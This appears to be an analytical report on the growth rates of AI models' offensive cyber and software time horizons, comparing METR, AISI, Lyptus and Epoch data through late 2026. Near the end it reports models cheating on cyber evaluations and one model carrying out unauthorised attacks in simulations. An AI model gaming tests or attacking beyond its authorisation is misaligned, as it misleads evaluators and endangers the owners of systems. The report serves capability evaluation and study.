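A doubling time can be estimated from two models, but the estimate is uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gives 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 6.0 months at the low end and 2.5 months at the high end. A line fitted to ten or so models gives a steadier estimate,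 though still not a precise one. In a January 2026 post for METR (2026), a main author of the original study warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

The doubling time should be about the same for 50% and 80% horizons. If every model had the same β, both horizons would grow at exactly the same rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models, describes the two trends as very similar.

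### AISI's comparison

The closest matched comparison is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI's "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon on this suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

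AISI then calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software results from o1-preview onward, using the same 80% reliability. Neither figure includes Claude Mythos Preview. Both that model and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the cyber trend by a wide margin.

| Trend since late 2024 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, all models in the fit | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Cyber, leaving out the model that makes the trend look slowest | 4.1 months | 7.6 times |
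| Cyber, leaving out the model that makes the trend look fastest | 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| Software, METR's data | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Leaving out a single model can therefore make the cyber trend look faster than the software trend. The range from 4.1 to 5.0 months also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only how much the trend depends on any one model. It does not account for errors in the human times or for the choice of tasks.

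The accumulated difference is also small. Over the 17 months from o1-preview to February 2026, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the cyber horizon by about 12, and one of 4.2 months multiplies the software horizon by about 17, so software would have pulled ahead by about a third. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a single model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

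METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks alongside software engineering and machine learning tasks. If cyber and software capabilities progressed at different rates, this overlap would make the two trends look more alike than they are.

Cyber and software time horizons are closer than earlier work suggested. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. METR put the same model's 50% software horizon at 122 minutes on its older task suite. If the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, as is usual, the 80% software horizon would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes. Peters (2025) found a tenfold gap between cyber and software, and the smaller gap here supports the suspicion that his estimates of human completion times were too short.

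AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives success rates for both fields, from AISI's own tests. In late 2023, the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. The software gain is at least 2.5 in log-odds, and the cyber gain is a little under 2.2. This is another near-tie, since the periods don't match exactly and the tasks may not be equally hard.

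### Why the cyber estimate fell from eight months

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every eight months. It describes the change to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the eight-month figure came from models from early 2023 to mid-2025, and AISI called it an upper bound. The 4.7-month figure excludes 2023 and most of 2024 and includes newer models.

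The two estimates cover different periods, which could explain the whole fall in doubling time. Suppose the older estimate covers the 27 months from March 2023 to June 2025. A doubling time of eight months gives 3.4 doublings. If the horizon was already doubling every 4.7 months in the last nine months, 1.9 of those doublings happened then. The other 1.5 took 18 months, or about 12 months each. Both AISI estimates would then be right, and growth would have sped up once, in late 2024, and not again during 2025.

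The calculation assumes that the change came in late 2024, so it can't count as evidence for that date, although the timing would fit the view that reasoning models caused the change. A gradual acceleration from 2023 onwards could produce the same two estimates.

AISI also changed how it determined task lengths. Its earlier work used only expert estimates, some of which it later replaced with measured times. If experts had underestimated the longer tasks, this change would raise the newest models' horizons most and shorten the doubling time. AISI gives no breakdown, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. The switch from 50% to 80% reliability doesn't explain the fall in doubling time, because AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both levels.

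### What the cap and the missing long tasks do to the trend

AISI used a simple scaffold and capped every model at 2.5 million tokens per task. That cap is low for AISI, which allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expects that even more would improve performance there. But without the cap, recent models succeed so often on the narrow suite that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

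AISI finds that newer models benefit most from larger budgets, so the cap probably makes cyber progress look slower than it was. METR also sets token limits, but checks whether each model had a sufficient budget before publishing a horizon. A small distortion would explain the gap between 4.7 and 4.2 months. If the cap reduced the newest model's horizon by 25% and didn't affect the oldest model's, the two fields would have grown at the same rate over those 17 months.

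Because the token cap was fixed, the cyber trend can't be explained by AISI giving later models more tokens. Later models could still have used more of their allowance. For example, an older model that stopped after 200,000 tokens would have left most of its allowance unused.

The simple scaffold may distort the trend in the opposite direction. AISI compared the SWE-bench scores of agents using the best outside scaffolds with those of the best models in a minimal scaffold. The better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024, but this advantage appears to have shrunk since. If hacking followed the same pattern, the simple scaffold understated the abilities of older models most, and the measured cyber trend is steeper than the progress of the best available agents.

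Long tasks are scarce in both cyber and software. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, few of them with human timings, and the longest takes 12 hours. METR has 31 tasks of that length but measured human times for only five. Using 80% horizons helps a little, because the curve crosses 80% among shorter tasks, where there is more data. The long tasks still affect the result, because a single slope, β, is fitted to the whole curve.

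Errors in the human times also distort results more for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be overestimates, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction, which METR calls very uncertain, reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. A similar bias in AISI's times would make the recent cyber trend look too steep.

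### The Lyptus study

*Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Lyptus Research, covers a longer period of growth in hacking ability. Its main result, as quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), is that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those since 2024. The 5.7-month trend includes models without reasoning training, which AISI's 4.7-month trend leaves out.

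Lyptus used the five task sets from Peters's study and added two, CVEBench and CyberGym. CVEBench uses known vulnerabilities in real software. In CyberGym, the model must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers a memory-safety flaw in a program. The additions address a limitation Peters had noted in his own study, that every long task was a CTF challenge. The Lyptus study covers 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts helped set the human completion times.

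The two strongest models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but about seven hours on METR's private tasks alone. Both models are above Lyptus's two trend lines, so the doubling time may recently have been shorter than 5.7 months.

These horizons depend heavily on how much text the models could use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, which would take about ten months of new models at 5.7 months per doubling.

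The larger token budget probably doesn't explain the whole gain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. If Lyptus kept the earlier successes, the model got a second attempt at the tasks it had failed as well as more tokens.

METR's data allow a rough estimate of how much a retry alone lengthens the time horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5.3-Codex behaved similarly on hacking tasks and solved the mixed ones half the time, a retry with no extra tokens would raise its success rate near the horizon from 50% to about 58%. With β at 0.86, this would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The extra tokens would then account for a factor of 2.3,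 equivalent to about seven months of progress.

The 10.5-hour figure also seems to lie beyond the tasks that Lyptus ran. According to the unsigned summary, the longest task in any of the seven sets was 6.8 hours. If so, the fitted curve was still above 50% at the longest task, and the 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The model clearly did much better with more tokens, but a precise horizon above seven hours is unreliable.

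Lyptus tested the larger budget, 10 million tokens, on only one model. If older models could not have made use of that many tokens, the doubling time at that budget would be shorter than 5.7 months. If they could have, the trend line would shift up with about the same slope. Rerunning GPT-4o and o3 with the same budget would show which is closer, and doing the same on METR's software tasks would show whether extra tokens help more with hacking than with software.

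### Which trend steepened more

The length of tasks that models could complete was already growing exponentially before o1, so steep growth afterward doesn't show that reasoning training caused it. Estimating its effect requires comparing each trend's growth rate before and after o1. If reasoning training helped hacking more than software work, the cyber trend should have steepened more.

Lyptus and METR each give two doubling times, one since 2019 and one since 2024. Dividing the longer time by the shorter shows how much the pace increased. METR has two versions of its trend because it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026.

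| Record | Since 2019 | Since 2024 | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, Lyptus | 9.8 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 times |
| Software, METR's new suite | 196.5 days (6.5 months) | 88.6 days (2.9 months) | 2.2 times |
| Software, METR's old suite | 195.8 days (6.4 months) | 108.9 days (3.6 months) | 1.8 times |

On the new suite, growth in task length rose from 1.9 doublings a year to 4.1 for software, and from 1.2 to 2.1 for cyber. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that reasoning training favoured hacking. On the old suite, the two trends steepened by almost the same proportion.

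METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. On the new suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR also reused the old scores for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them, so its figure for the trend since 2019 combines results from two suites.

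### Separating the overlapping periods

The trend since 2019 includes the fast years since 2024, so the ratio of the two doubling times understates how much the pace changed. A rough correction is to treat each record as two straight lines that meet in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

In Lyptus's record, the cyber horizon doubled every 9.8 months between GPT-2 in February 2019 and the models of February 2026, or about 8.5 times in 84 months. This agrees with The Decoder's account, in which the horizon grew from 30 seconds to about three hours. The last 23 months contain 4.0 of those doublings, one every 5.7 months. The other 4.5 took about 61 months, or 13.5 months each, so the doubling rate rose by a factor of about 2.4.

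The same calculation for METR's records, which end with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, gives a factor of 3.8 on the new task suite and 2.5 on the old one. Software therefore sped up much more than hacking on the new suite, but by about the same amount on the old one.

These factors are approximate because a fitted line need not pass through its first and last models, and the newest models in Lyptus's data are above its lines. The early slopes also depend on very few models. Lyptus's data include only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from before 2024, so one bad estimate could change the early cyber slope considerably.

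### Why 2024 is an awkward place to divide the trend

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a trend that begins in January 2024 includes models from before the change it is supposed to measure. The only 2024 models in Lyptus's list are Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. The next is o3, from April 2025. The list omits both versions of o1 and has no other models from the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. The slope across that gap reflects everything developers improved in the meantime, including tool use.

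METR's data covers more models from the same period. Its 2024 models include the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well as the reasoning models o1-preview and o1. If growth sped up starting with the non-reasoning models, that would be evidence against reasoning training as the cause. However, METR fits one line to all the models since 2024, so the fit can't show when in that year the pace changed.

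Software time horizons also grew little in 2023. On METR's new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6. GPT-4o, from May 2024, reached about 5 minutes. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 196.5 days, the horizon would have been about 16 minutes by then. Some of the steep rise since 2024 may therefore be recovery from an unusually flat period. Lyptus tested no model from 2023, so its data can't show whether hacking horizons stalled too.

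If the trend starts a year earlier, in 2023, METR's doubling time on the new suite is 130.8 days, and the increase in pace falls from 2.2 times to 1.5 times. Lyptus's main figures don't include a cyber trend from 2023.

METR's March 2026 correction matters less. Its fitting program had included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and those of early 2024 models didn't change, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 to about 93 days, and the speedup in software would stay close to 2.2 times. A twofold error in Opus 4.5's horizon would matter more, moving the doubling time to anywhere between 78 and 103 days.

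Starting both recent trends at the first reasoning models reverses the result, with cyber speeding up more than software. Using AISI's figures since late 2024 and the same long-run trends, the doubling time fell from 9.8 months to 4.7 for cyber, making growth 2.1 times as fast, and from 6.5 months to 4.2 for software, making growth 1.5 times as fast. This version has a better starting date but a worse match between tasks, because the early cyber trend comes from Lyptus and the recent one from AISI. It also combines 50% and 80% horizons. These flaws make it no better than the other versions, but the difference between cyber and software changes sign too easily to be well established.

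Even a clear difference between the cyber and software trends could have several explanations, because developers also improved tool use and gave models longer contexts during these years, and either change could have helped one field more than the other. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that software progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing costs. This is plausible because developers can multiply a small budget more easily than a large one. If the growth of reinforcement learning was driving both trends, cyber progress should slow at about the same time.

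## April to December 2026: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Hacking scores rose unusually fast in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited access to a small group, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Both models beat the trend that AISI had measured since late 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September. It is less clear whether coding skill rose as fast. These models and their immediate predecessors are all reasoning models, so the introduction of reasoning training can't explain the latest gains, but more reasoning training might.

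### Expert tasks and an exhausted test

AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four levels. The top level, "expert", corresponds to ten or more years of experience, and no model could complete any task at this level before April 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's scores for four models.

| Model | Expert CTF score | Log-odds relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
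| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.82 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | −0.15 |

All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, consistent with five runs on each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 had only three more successes than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 has a standard error of about 0.3 if the runs are independent, or 0.65 if all five runs on a task have the same result. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, so the model's score differs between reports by more than the gap between the two leaders.

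A gain of 0.82 is well below the 2.15 that OpenAI reported on its own CTF challenges in November 2025. The expert scores alone would not suggest a break in the trend.

The stronger evidence comes from AISI's narrow cyber suite, which it uses to estimate time horizons. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. With so few failures, the suite can show that both models are above the 4.7-month trend but not how far above. AISI could not tell whether they mark a new trend or a one-off jump.

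Because AISI kept the same token limit and simple agent as before, the models themselves must have improved.

### "The Last Ones"

CTF tasks mostly test one skill at a time. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

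Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development, which finished in 6 of 10. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45%, a gap that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3.

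Neither network had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly than the number of finished attacks. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16 and never finished an attack.

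### How steady progress can produce a jump

A model can go from almost never completing a long attack to completing it routinely while its success rate on each step rises steadily. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes a 32-step attack 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. The table compares this attack with a five-step task.

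| Failure rate per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 3% |
| 5% | 77% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 44% |
| 1% | 95% | 72% |

The failure rate falls by half or a little more from each row to the next. Results on the short task improve most near the top of the table, and results on the long task improve most near the bottom. If fixing a typical GitHub issue is like the short task and attacking a network is like the long one, hacking scores will rise sharply as coding scores level off, even though the model is improving at the same rate in both.

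Using log-odds doesn't remove this effect. When the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, the log-odds of success rise by 1.7 on the short task and 2.4 on the long one.

The step counts from "The Last Ones" fit this simple model fairly well. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a failure rate of about 4.7% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 2.4%. At those rates, the model predicts about 2 finished attacks in 10 attempts for Opus 4.6 and between 4 and 5 for Mythos Preview. The actual numbers were 0 and 3, which are lower but not implausible with so few attempts.

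A threshold effect can explain why finished attacks appeared suddenly, but it doesn't explain why the failure rate halved in the two months between the models' releases.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

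### Software and general results for the same models

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. In 2026, Epoch's Capabilities Index, which covers many fields, grew at close to its earlier rate.

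The threshold effect can't account for all of that seven-month lead, because Mythos Preview made large gains on two tests that give partial credit. Epoch scores one of them, AISI's networks, by the average share of steps completed. In the other, ExploitBench, models must develop attacks on known weaknesses in a browser's JavaScript engine. Part of the lead could still come from a threshold, because Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitGym, where a model scores zero unless it gains full control over what code the target runs.

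For software, AISI calculated that including Mythos Preview shortens METR's doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. If METR's data held ten other models spread evenly from September 2024 to February 2026, Mythos Preview would need to be about half a doubling above the trend line to have this effect. That is about two months of progress, or one to three months after allowing for rounding.

The leads of seven months in hacking and two months in software probably describe different versions of Mythos Preview, so the gap between them may not reflect a real difference between the two fields. METR's results page labels the version it tested as an early one, and Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. If an early version was two or three months ahead in hacking and one to three months ahead in software, its leads in the two fields would not differ meaningfully.

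METR may also have missed part of a software gain, because it has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Testing the April version on harder software tasks would help settle whether hacking ability improved more than software ability.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue long-term trends rather than marking a sudden jump. It cites an early-2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026, and judges the forecast largely correct. The forecast's accuracy is evidence of steady progress in coding but not in hacking, and the forecast period ended before Mythos Preview came out. The benchmark is also a poor guide at that level, because OpenAI's audit implied that a model could score only about 84% without passing flawed tests.

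### GPT-6 Astra and the "Zero Energy" network

AISI responded to the April results by building harder networks. It spent five months on "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike "The Last Ones", the network has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

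AISI published its results on December 1. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | none | not applicable | not applicable |
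| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. The five hours in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which block such requests in the public versions.
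- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to alerts.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details.
- One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

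GPT-5.6 Sol probably faced the same misconfigured router, in which case the fault doesn't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. But because of the fault, the test provides little evidence of whether models can break in from outside. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

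The observed success rate on "Zero Energy" rose from zero to 100% in about two months, and the simple threshold model fits this change less well than it fits the results on "The Last Ones". Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. If "Zero Energy" also took 32 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate was 20%, the failure rate per step would have had to fall from 4.9% to 0.9% or less, a more than fivefold drop.

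One especially hard obstacle could produce the same pattern even if the models had improved less overall. If every route to the goal requires solving a problem that only the newer models can solve, the older model will always fail, however good it is at everything else. AISI's observations fit this explanation. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier networks.

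### How widely Astra's gains spread

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a second outside test, which compared the same two OpenAI models on a broader range of tasks. The table below gives the results. FrontierCyber uses current, real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench tests complete operations, and the last three rows show results for separate skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Log-odds gain |
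|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 15% | 38% | 1.24 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.36 |
| Network attack | 94% | 100% | undefined |
| Vulnerability research | 85% | 100% | undefined |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% | 0.04 |

The FrontierCyber gain is one of the better established of 2026, because its standard error is only about 0.23. Known solutions probably don't explain all of it either, since Astra found several vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

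CyScenarioBench counts only completed operations, so the threshold effect should be strong there. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the benchmark's scenarios. Epoch lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%, and Astra then doubled that. The effect explains the FrontierCyber results less easily, since Astra solved none of the hardest group of challenges and failed most of the medium and hard ones.

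Evasion did not improve. A general rise in ability should have improved it at least a little, unless something about the tasks, such as a few being nearly impossible, kept both models' scores at about half.

OpenAI's own tests also show a large gain. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material before, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens, so a larger token budget doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High".

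Cheating makes all these scores somewhat uncertain. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. When OpenAI planted opportunities to cheat in its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use them 56% of the time and Astra never did. If testers missed some cheating, it may have inflated Sol's scores more than Astra's and made Astra's gain look smaller. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI's result may not hold in other settings.

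### A by-product of general progress, or hacking practice

AISI and Anthropic both see the April results as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The timing offers some support for this view, since two companies reached similar expert CTF scores within weeks of each other, as one would expect if hacking ability follows from improvements that all leading developers are making. The threshold effect also supports it, because it shows how ordinary progress could cause a sudden rise in completed attacks.

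The rival explanation is that developers trained these models on hacking tasks. Such training can work with little data, as the CTF-Dojo experiment raised scores with 486 successful transcripts. The *Cyber-Zero* study found no benefit from practice at fixing GitHub issues. Xiaomi disclosed that it included cybersecurity in its reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6.

Hacking tasks have also become better training material, because a model that solves half of AISI's expert tasks produces many successful attempts to train on, which were scarce in 2024.

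Developers have commercial reasons to train models in cyber skills. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing, in which partner companies use Mythos Preview to secure their software, and OpenAI offers cyber capabilities to defenders through its Daybreak programme. These reasons aren't evidence that either company did such training, however. In its account of Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect security restrictions, but doesn't mention training it to hack.

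The uneven gains are consistent with either general improvement or targeted training. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning known weaknesses into working attacks, but was less sure that it was much better at finding weaknesses. In curl, a heavily audited software library, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Building an attack takes many dependent steps, so general improvements in reliability should help most there. But attacks are also easy to check automatically, so they are well suited to targeted training.

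Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview comes closest to isolating the effect of late training. They presumably share most of their pre-training, yet the early version was near GPT-5.5 on hacking and the April version was far ahead. Something Anthropic did late in development seems to have added the equivalent of several months of progress. It could have been more general reinforcement learning, hacking practice or both. Coding scores for both versions would help distinguish these explanations, since general training should have raised coding too.

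Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests another test. Beam is a model with freely available weights, built by the American company Reflection for coding, reasoning and work with tools. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts during four weeks of reinforcement learning. The report lists seven areas of practice:

- software engineering
- terminal use
- mathematics and science
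- competitive coding
- web search
- professional knowledge work
- general tool use

The list does not include hacking. Reflection says Beam's capabilities kept improving as the company added reinforcement learning. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, so there is no earlier release from which to calculate paired gains in hacking and coding. But its coding scores are close to those of GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability AISI has measured.

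| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 66.1% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1% | 81.0% |

AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". If hacking skill comes mainly from coding and general ability, Beam should score about as well as GLM-5.2 on the same tests. A much lower score would suggest that part of GLM-5.2's hacking ability comes from something its coding scores don't measure, and practice on hacking tasks would be an obvious possibility.
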